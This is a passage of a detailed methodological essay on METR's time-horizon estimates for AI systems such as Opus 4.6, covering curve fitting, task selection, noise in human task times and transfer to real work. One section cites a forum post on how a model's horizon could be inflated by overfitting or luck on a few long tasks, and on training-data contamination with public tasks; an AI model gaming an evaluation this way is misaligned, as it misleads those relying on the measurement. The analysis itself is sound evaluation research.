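Barry compared how well different curves predict by using cross-validation, which means leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, predicting the results on the missing family, and repeating this for every family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each AI adds more noise than information. Barry found this by replacing METR's penalty, which pulled slopes towards zero, with one that pulled them towards their average.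 Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and in the limit all the slopes are the same.

The choice has a large effect on the estimates for Opus 4.6. Calculated from the percentages in Barry's results, its 50% horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes with the common slope instead of 12 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 35 minutes instead of 1 hour 10. This is some reason to think 12 hours is too high, but the cross-validation score averages over all the systems, most of which are far from the edge of the suite, so a common slope could be best on average and still wrong for Opus 4.6. Several other curves, including METR's own, also predicted almost as well, so the data don't clearly favour 8 hours over 12.

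### The influence of a few tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench problems. An AI might have seen public tasks in training, so an analyst could reasonably leave them out. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% in either direction for most systems, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. One of its problems involves training a small chat model, which Opus 4.5 never passed and Opus 4.6 passed every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems ask for the best possible result on some measure, such as speed, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at that kind of work. Barry suspects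 that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post published by the user shash42 in December 2025, pointed to this weakness before Opus 4.6 came out. It argued that an AI's horizon would probably rise further if it got the tasks of eight hours or more right, whether by luck or by overfitting. Barry's result confirms that success on a handful of long tasks can add hours to the estimate, though it does not show that anyone gamed the test.

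Barry concludes that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's change of task suite in January 2026 supports this. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because the tasks had changed. This increase is as large as the whole spread between reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, and the choice of curve matters less for GPT-5, which was well inside the range of the tasks.

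Barry also writes that the published intervals already include uncertainty about tasks. But they leave out shifts like January's in the population of tasks, and METR acknowledges that it updated its task pool without rigid selection criteria. If a new suite contained many more optimisation problems, Opus 4.6 would probably do better on it.

### Nguyen and Fithian's curve

All of these fits take a task's human time as the measure of its difficulty. School and university tests usually work differently. Item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many of them, estimates the difficulty of each question from the answers, together with the ability of each person. Nguyen and Fithian applied this idea to METR's data, which gave them 26 AIs, 228 tasks and 79 families. They started from the logistic curve with a common slope and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function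 of it:

$$\ln \frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, g(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, and $g$ converts human time into difficulty for AIs. In METR's model, $g$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never falls. Every AI shares the same $g$. Barry had also tried splines but fitted a separate one for each AI, which probably explains why those splines predicted less well.

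In a second model, Nguyen and Fithian allowed tasks that take humans the same time $t$ to differ in difficulty. Each task's difficulty is $g(\log_2 t)$ plus two random amounts, one shared by its family and one specific to the task. The shared amount replaces METR's family weights and explicitly models why similar tasks produce similar results.

In both models, $g$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a typical 30-minute task is hardly any harder for AIs than a typical 2-minute task. METR's straight line can't flatten there, so it fits poorly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. These systems' horizons change the most under the new models. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis does little to settle the horizon of Opus 4.6.

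The second model also deals with repeated runs. If an AI had an even chance on a task and its runs were independent, six runs would all agree only 3% of the time. Across all tasks, easy and hard, the fitted baseline curve implies that about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous, but 83% are. Much of the apparent randomness therefore comes from which task the AI gets, as with GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours. Repeating a run adds little information in that case. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, for example, six runs would provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. METR's bootstrap largely accounts for this correlation because it resamples whole tasks before runs, but METR would still learn more from new tasks than from more attempts at the old ones.

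Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out data by dividing the families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used four scores. Two measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the results. The other two evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They applied each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 comparisons. Both models did better than the common-slope logistic curve in all 12, and that curve did better than METR's original in 11.

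The 12 comparisons use the same tasks and runs, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate tests would be. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for the new models comes from the pooled results and from the straight line's visibly poor fit to the observed success rates of the GPT-4-era systems.

### Comparing jumps in the horizon

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the first rise crosses the flat region, where a small gain in ability makes the horizon much longer, and Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first rise is far easier than the second. Comparing the pace of progress in two periods by counting doublings would therefore overstate progress in the period when the best systems crossed that region.

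The flat region also magnifies errors. An AI's 50% horizon is the human time $t$ at which $g(\log_2 t)$ equals $\alpha_j / \beta$. By the first-order formula, the error in the logarithm of the horizon is the error in that ratio divided by the slope of $g$. Where $g$ is a fifth as steep as elsewhere, the same uncertainty about an AI's ability produces an interval five times as wide on METR's chart.

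Nguyen and Fithian found, however, that METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability even if a horizon such as "12 minutes" is a poor description of a particular system. They stretched and shifted the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their second model to fit METR's scale, and the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. This was a closer match than their own horizons gave. METR's straight line averages out the flat region, so its numbers track an AI's ability over the whole suite rather than the length of task it completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot* similarly found that plain accuracy on the longer software tasks predicts the steady trend.

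The conversion into human time also matters when a decision depends on a threshold in hours, such as the developer's threshold of 167 hours, which is more than five times the length of METR's longest task. Nguyen and Fithian warn that $g$ could be flat or steep beyond the present range. If it is flat between 30 and 167 hours, an AI that reaches a 30-hour horizon will reach 167 hours soon afterwards, but if it is steep, the wait will be longer than the trend implies. We can't tell which is true by fitting a curve to the current suite.

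Longer tasks would help. Kinniment and colleagues published new results in November 2026, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Analysts will need to check whether difficulty still rises in a straight line over the added range, because fitting a model that assumes a straight line cannot show whether the relationship curves.

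### What the published interval covers

Cotra reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval covers random variation in which task families, tasks and runs ended up in the data. The rest of the measurement model is assumed and held fixed, including the logistic form, the separate slope for each AI, the family weights, the pass thresholds and the decision to include public tasks. The human times are also held fixed, although ErnestScribbler found that including their random errors widens the intervals only modestly.

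The software that runs the AI is also held fixed. When METR moved to a new evaluation system, it ran five AIs on the old tasks with both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with the new one, at 164 minutes compared with 122, though some of that difference is noise between runs. METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes in its estimates to the software.

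With a horizon of 12 hours and a doubling time of 131 days, the developer's date for a 167-hour horizon is 498 days after the release of Opus 4.6. The table shows how the alternatives change that date if the doubling time stays the same. The horizons for the common slope are back-calculated from Barry's results.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change in the 167-hour date |
|---|---|---|
| Published interval, lower end | 5.3 hours | 154 days later |
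| Published interval, upper end | 66 hours | 322 days earlier |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 54 days later |
| One slope for all AIs | 8.4 hours | 68 days later |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 97 days later |
| Private tasks only, one slope for all AIs | 5.8 hours | 138 days later |

Each alternative stays inside the published interval, as Barry emphasises, partly because the interval is so wide. The alternatives still matter, because the interval describes sampling error around METR's analysis. If METR had used only private tasks and a common slope, both defensible choices, its estimate would have been 5.8 hours, with its own interval. That is half the published horizon and almost at the bottom of the published range.

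No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper end of 66 hours comes entirely from extending the logistic curve past the data. Some redrawn data sets by chance contain few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, and the curves fitted to them cross 50% far beyond the longest task. Every redraw assumes the same logistic shape, and a different shape would give a different upper end. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to most of this interval.

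All four alternatives in the table also delay the date, probably by more than the table shows. The same changes affect older systems less than Opus 4.6, so refitting the trend with the lower horizons would make it less steep. The developer would have more doublings to wait for, and each would take longer.

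## Errors in the human task times that set the scale

METR's curve, and every alternative that Barry tried, relates an AI's success on a task to how long the task takes humans. An error in the human times therefore moves the point where the curve crosses 50%, even if METR scored every attempt correctly. METR's fit and published intervals treat the human times as exact, although these times are measurements or guesses.

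### How METR times a task

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to attempt its tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people attempt a typical task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, so successes of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, regardless of how many other people failed.

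METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded. For these tasks, it uses either an estimate by a researcher, who may consult an expert, or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. Cotra points out that long tasks have estimates more often than shorter ones do. The long tasks also largely determine where the curves of the strongest systems cross 50%.

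In METR's note on modelling assumptions, Barry measured the random error in both timed attempts and estimates of how long tasks take people. For the timed attempts, Barry assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks with several successes to estimate how much that factor varies. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. Barry then compared estimates with later successful attempts at the same tasks. About 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4.

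An expert's guess at how long a task takes is not much worse than timing one person. On a natural log scale, the standard deviation is 1.05 for a guess and 0.78 for a single attempt. Averaging four successful attempts halves the 0.78 to 0.39, which puts 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.65 of the true average.

### Why noisy times flatten the curve

Suppose an AI passes every task that takes humans less than four hours and fails every longer one. If the human times are recorded exactly, its success rate drops from 100% to 0% at four hours. But suppose the recorded times are often wrong by a factor of two. The AI then passes some three-hour tasks that METR has recorded as six hours, and fails some five-hour tasks recorded as two and a half. Its success rate appears to fall gradually over a wide range of lengths, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

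Noise also makes the longest recorded times too long on average. A task recorded at 16 hours may really take less time or more. If tasks that take more than 16 hours are rarer than shorter ones, more of the times recorded as 16 hours are overestimates than underestimates.

To put numbers on this, let $x$ be the base-2 logarithm of a task's true length and $w$ the logarithm of its recorded length, which is $x$ plus an independent error. If both $x$ and the error follow normal distributions, the tasks recorded at $w$ have an average true value of

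$$\mathrm{E}[x \mid w] = \mu + r\,(w - \mu), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of $x$, $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the true values, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The ratio $r$ is the share of the variance in recorded lengths that comes from real differences between tasks.

Suppose the median task takes 30 minutes, and the SD is 3 doublings for the true lengths and 1 doubling for the errors. Then $r$ is 0.9. A recorded time of 16 hours is 5 doublings above the median, so the true length averages 4.5 doublings above it, or about 11 hours. For estimated times, Barry's figure of 1.05 puts the SD of the errors at about 1.5 doublings, which lowers $r$ to 0.8. The true length of a task estimated at 16 hours then averages about 4 doublings above the median, or about 8 hours.

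The AI's horizon moves for the same reason. If the AI has an even chance at a true log length of $H$, its success rate crosses 50% at the recorded length where the average true value equals $H$:

$$w = \mu + \frac{H - \mu}{r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, a true horizon of 8 hours, which is 4 doublings above the median, is estimated at 4.4 doublings above it, or nearly 11 hours. The estimate for a horizon below the median is too short. Unlike in this simple model, METR's shortest tasks have much more precise times, so the problem mostly affects long horizons.

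Barry expects the opposite error in the 80% horizon. When a hard task's recorded time is far too short, the AI's failures on it are counted among short tasks, which the AI should almost always pass. Like failures on easy tasks, these make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon.

Noise in the recorded times could also contribute to the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, since they took those times as given. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because difficulty rises steeply with recorded time among longer tasks, whose times are probably at least as noisy.

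### Capping the times and extrapolating to zero noise

Nobody knows the true task lengths, so Barry tried two indirect ways to find out how much the noise matters. The simpler one lowers every human time above eight hours to eight. This reduces the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15%, which would delay the developer's 167-hour date by 20 to 31 days at 131 days per doubling. Some systems still have horizons above eight hours after this change, which Barry takes as evidence that the long horizons don't come from gross overestimates of the longest tasks.

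The cap is a limited test. Barry thinks several tasks really take eight hours or more, so the cap probably shortens some correct times. It also leaves wrong estimates below eight hours unchanged, such as an estimate of six hours for a two-hour task.

The other method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds noise to the data, observes how the horizon responds, and runs that response backwards. Barry's version works as follows:

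1. Assign each human time a noise variance on the log scale. This is $0.78^2/n$ for a task with $n$ successful attempts and $1.05^2$ for an estimate. The single-step tasks get none, because METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
2. Multiply each human time by a new random factor whose variance is $\lambda$ times the variance already there. Create 200 data sets like this for each of several values of $\lambda$.
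3. Fit the usual curve to every data set and record the horizon.
4. Find the value of $b$ for which $e^{b\lambda}$ best describes the ratio of the new horizons to the original one.
5. Set $\lambda = -1$, which corresponds to subtracting all the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by $e^{-b}$.

For Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That would delay the developer's date by 85 days. The table compares the result for four of Barry's curves. The uncorrected horizons are back-calculated from the percentage changes.

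| Curve for Opus 4.6 | All tasks | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 7.2 h | 5.3 h |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 7.0 h | 5.2 h |
| Logistic, one slope for all AIs | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 5.8 h | 5.6 h |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 7.5 h | 5.2 h |

The four estimates from all tasks differ by a factor of up to 1.4 before the correction and by less than 1.2 after it, so much of the disagreement between curves may come from how they respond to errors in the human times. The common-slope curve changes least. When every AI has the same slope, the program can fit a single AI only by moving its curve left or right until it predicts the right total number of passes, and errors in the human times don't change that total. This is an advantage of the common slope in addition to its slightly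 better predictions.

SIMEX is itself very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, 95% of the resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 were between 0% and 150% higher. The extrapolation to zero noise also depends on the shape of the curve, which can't be checked against data because one can add noise to the human times but not remove it. Barry's exponential implies that doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by 57% on average. A straight line through the same two points would cut the horizon by 57% at zero noise, to about 5 hours.

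Barry estimates that the 50% horizon for the strongest systems should fall by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible. The 80% horizon should perhaps rise by 20%, with a range from 0% to 50%. For systems before Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times, including those based on few attempts or guesses, through to the horizons and doubling times. ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of counting failed human attempts.

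Errors in the human times widen the horizons' intervals by only 14%, even though individual times can be wrong by a factor of 3 or 4. One reason is that errors in different tasks partly cancel. Another is that if these errors are independent of the sampling error, the variances add rather than the SDs. A 14% increase in the SD is a 30% increase in the variance, so the human times could be contributing an error more than half as large as the sampling error.

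Widening the interval does not correct the upward shift that noise causes at the long end. If an analyst redraws each human time at random around its recorded value, the redrawn times contain the original error plus a new one. The simulation stage of SIMEX does the same thing, and it raised the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6. To remove the shift, the analyst has to treat the true task lengths as unknown and estimate them together with the curve. Barry suggests a Bayesian model for this.

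Systematic errors don't cancel across tasks. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a shared error as large as the typical spread between people. That is close to Barry's measurement, an SD of 0.78 on the log scale, which is a factor of 2.2. Such an error could arise if METR's contractors were, as a group, much faster or slower than the professionals whose work the developer has in mind. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts who already know a project, because its contractors start without that knowledge.

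Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up after four. METR's method uses only the successful attempts and gives a human time of about 2.4 hours. But the two who gave up would have needed more than four hours, so a typical person in this group needs more than three. Counting the failed attempts made the human times longer, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. With that increase, the developer's date would come 47 to 73 days earlier.

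METR's choice to leave out failed human attempts is reasonable if human time means the time needed by somebody who can do the task, but it makes the task look too short if human time means the time needed by a typical professional. A company that compares the cost of AI with the cost of its own staff probably wants the typical professional's time, including the time of those who get stuck.

This correction goes in the opposite direction to Barry's. Combining a 36% reduction with a 28–47% increase gives a horizon of 9.8 to 11.3 hours for Opus 4.6, fairly close to METR's 12. This calculation is rough, because including the failures would change the noise as well as the times. It suggests that applying only one of the two corrections could produce an estimate further from the truth than METR's original.

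### Why the doubling time is more robust

The logistic curve explains why ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% while the horizons moved so much more. The curve depends on human time only through the ratio of the horizon to the task's length. Suppose METR records every true length $t$ as $T = ct$, with the same factor $c$ for all tasks. The AI's odds of success are then

$$\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta} = \left(\frac{ch}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

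The fit therefore returns $ch$ instead of $h$ for every system and leaves the slope $\beta$ unchanged. If the best horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, the measured horizon after $s$ days satisfies

$$\log_2 (ch) = \log_2 (ch_0) + \frac{s}{d}$$

On a logarithmic chart, the factor $c$ moves the whole line up or down by $\log_2 c$ but leaves its slope at $1/d$, so even a large error of this kind does not change the doubling time $d$. It does change the date at which the line reaches a fixed threshold, by $d \log_2 c$. If the threshold were instead the difficulty of a particular METR task, the factor would multiply both the horizon and the threshold, and the date would not change.

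The argument fails when the error depends on the length of the task. A simple case is $T = ct^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 1 if the error is the same at every length. Substituting for $t$ gives

$$\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta} = \left(\frac{ch^{\gamma}}{T}\right)^{\beta/\gamma}$$

The measured horizon is now $ch^{\gamma}$, and its logarithm grows by $\gamma/d$ per day. The measured doubling time is $d/\gamma$.

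ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The available data could not test this, and ErnestScribbler asks METR for data that could. Skilled people finish faster, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. Suppose the recorded scale covers 10 doublings, from one minute to 17 hours, but would have covered 11 if equally skilled people had done every task. A measured doubling time of 131 days would then really be 119 days.

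METR reports that its contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Skill therefore varies with the type of task, but this does not show whether skill rises with task length.

The error could also go the other way if people work less efficiently on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which the success curves of AI systems and METR's human testers cross. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, a scenario the post's author considers in a reply, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one moves their crossing point a long way. The estimated date for human-level performance changed much less, from early to late 2026.

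If the times at the 17-hour end of METR's scale were overestimated twofold, the 10 recorded doublings would be only 9 true ones, and the doubling time in METR's trend would be 146 days instead of 131. Random noise has a similar effect because it exaggerates the horizons of only the newest systems. The horizon doubled 7.6 times between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. With Barry's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled 7.0 times, so each doubling took 9% longer. A trend fitted through all the systems in between would change less.

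### Longer tasks with estimated times

METR's update of 20 November 2026 extends the scale with tasks estimated to take people much longer. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, both of which matter more as tasks get longer.

Opus 4.6 was too close to the top of the suite, and the new, longer tasks can show where a strong system starts to fail. But they also make the scale depend more heavily on estimates, and Barry's factor of 4 may not apply to these estimates. Barry could measure the error of an estimate only where people had also completed the task. Tasks that nobody has finished are likely to be longer and harder to estimate, so the errors in their estimates could well be larger.

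Timing people instead would be slow and expensive. Four successful attempts at a 167-hour task would take 668 hours, or four months of one professional's work. Four attempts at each of thirty such tasks would take ten years. Many attempts would probably fail, leaving METR with a few successes from unusually capable or persistent people.

Adding more long tasks with estimated times would shrink the interval around the horizon, because independent errors average out. It would not remove the flattening, which depends on how noisy each time is and not on the number of tasks. It also would not remove any bias the estimators share, such as overestimating long projects.

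A shared tendency of this kind could distort the trend considerably, because it affects only the systems strong enough for the long tasks to matter. At 131 days per doubling, the best horizon doubles 5.6 times in two years. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true lengths and the shorter times were right, one of those doublings would come from the error, and the real doubling time would be about 160 days. This 22% change is more than twice the largest in ErnestScribbler's variations. One way to check for such an error is to halve and double all the estimated times, leave the measured ones alone, and refit both the horizons and the trend.

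Newsroom America reports that one of the update's open-ended tasks required AI systems to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. It is hard to assign a human time to such a task because a person could spend a day or a month on it, and the result would usually get better with more work. The human time therefore depends on the quality that METR requires, so the pass threshold affects both the AI's success rate and the task's length. Raising the threshold lowers the success rate, which shortens the estimated horizon. It also increases the human time, which lengthens the horizon, so the net effect could go either way.

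## From test tasks to work in deployment

Even if the human times were exact, a 12-hour horizon would describe only how Opus 4.6 performs on METR's tasks, with METR's software and scoring. To predict how the model will perform in a company's own work, an analyst has to multiply the test result by the transfer factor $f$, the ratio of performance in real use to performance on the test.

Saying that an AI can fix 60% of software bugs because it scored 60% on a test assumes that $f$ is 1, with no uncertainty. That is right only if the tasks at work are similar to those in the test, are specified as clearly, and are judged by the same standard. The AI must also have similar tools, spend similar effort and get the same amount of help from people, which in tests is usually none. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work and has found that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

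The size of the factor depends on whether it multiplies the success rate or the horizon. On METR's curve, multiplying the horizon by $f$ multiplies the odds of success on every task by $f^{\beta}$. Suppose an AI succeeds on 60% of test tasks but only 30% of real ones of the same length, a ratio of 0.5. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.43, which with a slope of $\beta = 0.6$ means the horizon shrinks by a factor of 8. This is three doublings, or 13 months at 131 days each. An analyst who applied the 0.5 directly to the horizon would allow for only one doubling.

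### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Software projects are a good way to measure the effect of scoring, because the same code can go through automatic tests and then to a human reviewer. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The AI's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. This is close to what we would expect from the model's horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks.

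METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or too few tests. The real issues were therefore no harder than the test tasks, and nearly all of the gap came from the stricter standard. But only four of the 15 submissions had passed the automatic tests, which is a very small sample. If half of all submissions that pass were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain no fit ones 6% of the time.

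METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four active maintainers and five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 projects. Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change, the maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI and 47 by people that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of the changes by people, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this inconsistency. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

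The standard error of 2.7 is calculated as if the 68% were exact. That figure is based on 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 50%, but across that interval it could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

These comparisons apply to an AI that works alone and gets one attempt. Human developers usually revise their code after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that tests taken from software projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, and they may fail a correct solution that takes a different form. METR looked for this among submissions that had failed the tests and found it in only 1 of 27 issues.

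### Developers working with AI

At work, a person can often correct what the AI gets wrong. Success without help then matters less than uplift, such as the time that the person saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The effect is

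$$S = \frac{\mathrm{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathrm{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saves time. The developers expected −24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted −39% and −38%. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

The 18 issues in METR's review came from two of the projects in this trial. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the AI's submissions ready to merge, about half the time the maintainers had taken to do the work from scratch. Using the AI could therefore save time, but developers also spend time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output, and the 42 minutes was a rough guess.

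The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, which are now far out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, $S$ was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The intervals do not account for this selection effect, and collecting more data in the same way would not remove it.

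Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but no more reliable. In a METR survey (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR staff, who knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in value.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of task selection by giving every participant the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compares two AIs, it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI. Like many test tasks, this one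 also has a clear numerical goal, which much research lacks.

A saving on individual tasks may shrink further before it reaches a company's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so review became the bottleneck.

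### Differences between kinds of work

All of this evidence concerns software, and the factor can be very different for other work. METR's note on the limits of time horizons reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every 131 days, a forecast for such tasks that applied a factor of 1 to the software horizon would be about two years too early. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update also found AI systems weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

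For some work, no single factor can correct the horizon, because how long a task takes people hardly predicts whether an AI succeeds at it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager would accept the work without edits. The models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases. When a task took people ten times as long, the odds of success were only 24% lower, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. On METR's original tasks, the slope was four times as steep, so the same increase in length would reduce a 60% success rate to 34%.

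Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI quite well on METR's 228 tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a flatter slope across all jobs. Their slope was almost as flat for computer and mathematical occupations alone, so the difference from METR is not simply between software and other jobs. They suspect it arises because METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while theirs are open-ended. Errors in human times also flatten a curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Barry's measurements for METR imply a median error of about a factor of 2 for an expert's estimate.

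A flat curve makes horizons and doubling times hard to interpret. If log-odds of success rise by $\delta$ per month and fall by $b$ for each tenfold increase in task length, the length at which an AI has a given success rate doubles every

$$\frac{b \log_{10} 2}{\delta} \text{ months}$$

Mertens and colleagues estimate this doubling time at 2.7 months for the best models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. With METR's steeper slope, the same monthly improvement would give a doubling time of 10.8 months, so the fast doubling mostly reflects the flat curve. Over the same period, the failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

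The study is also a test, and its conditions differ from real use. Each task came with all the information it needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and the sample excluded tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to reduce the time needed by at least 10%.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work. It tests AI on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

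In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Opus 4.6 later completed 4.2%. Its 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about the length of the median project, so with a transfer factor of 1 it should have completed roughly half of the projects. The ratio of its actual success rate to its expected one was therefore about 0.08.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, more than six times the best score of October 2025. Someone who treated the factor measured in 2025 as permanent would now badly underestimate what AI can do in this kind of work.

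Part of the increase may come from better tools. For the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $150 and up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until the first had improved it. A client who gives the AI a simpler setup can expect worse results.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to apply time horizons to these projects and found that success does not fall as human time rises. An AI may finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Even the index leaves out some real work, including projects that require talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to track real usefulness. They warn, however, that a high score would not mean that AI can take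 over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and largely self-contained.

### Factors above 1

Real users sometimes have advantages that the test lacked. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR does not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that many developers use, and argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from such tools. Users can also attempt a task several times. If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, though the user only benefits if they can recognise the successful one. The gain is usually smaller because repeated runs on METR's tasks mostly give the same result.

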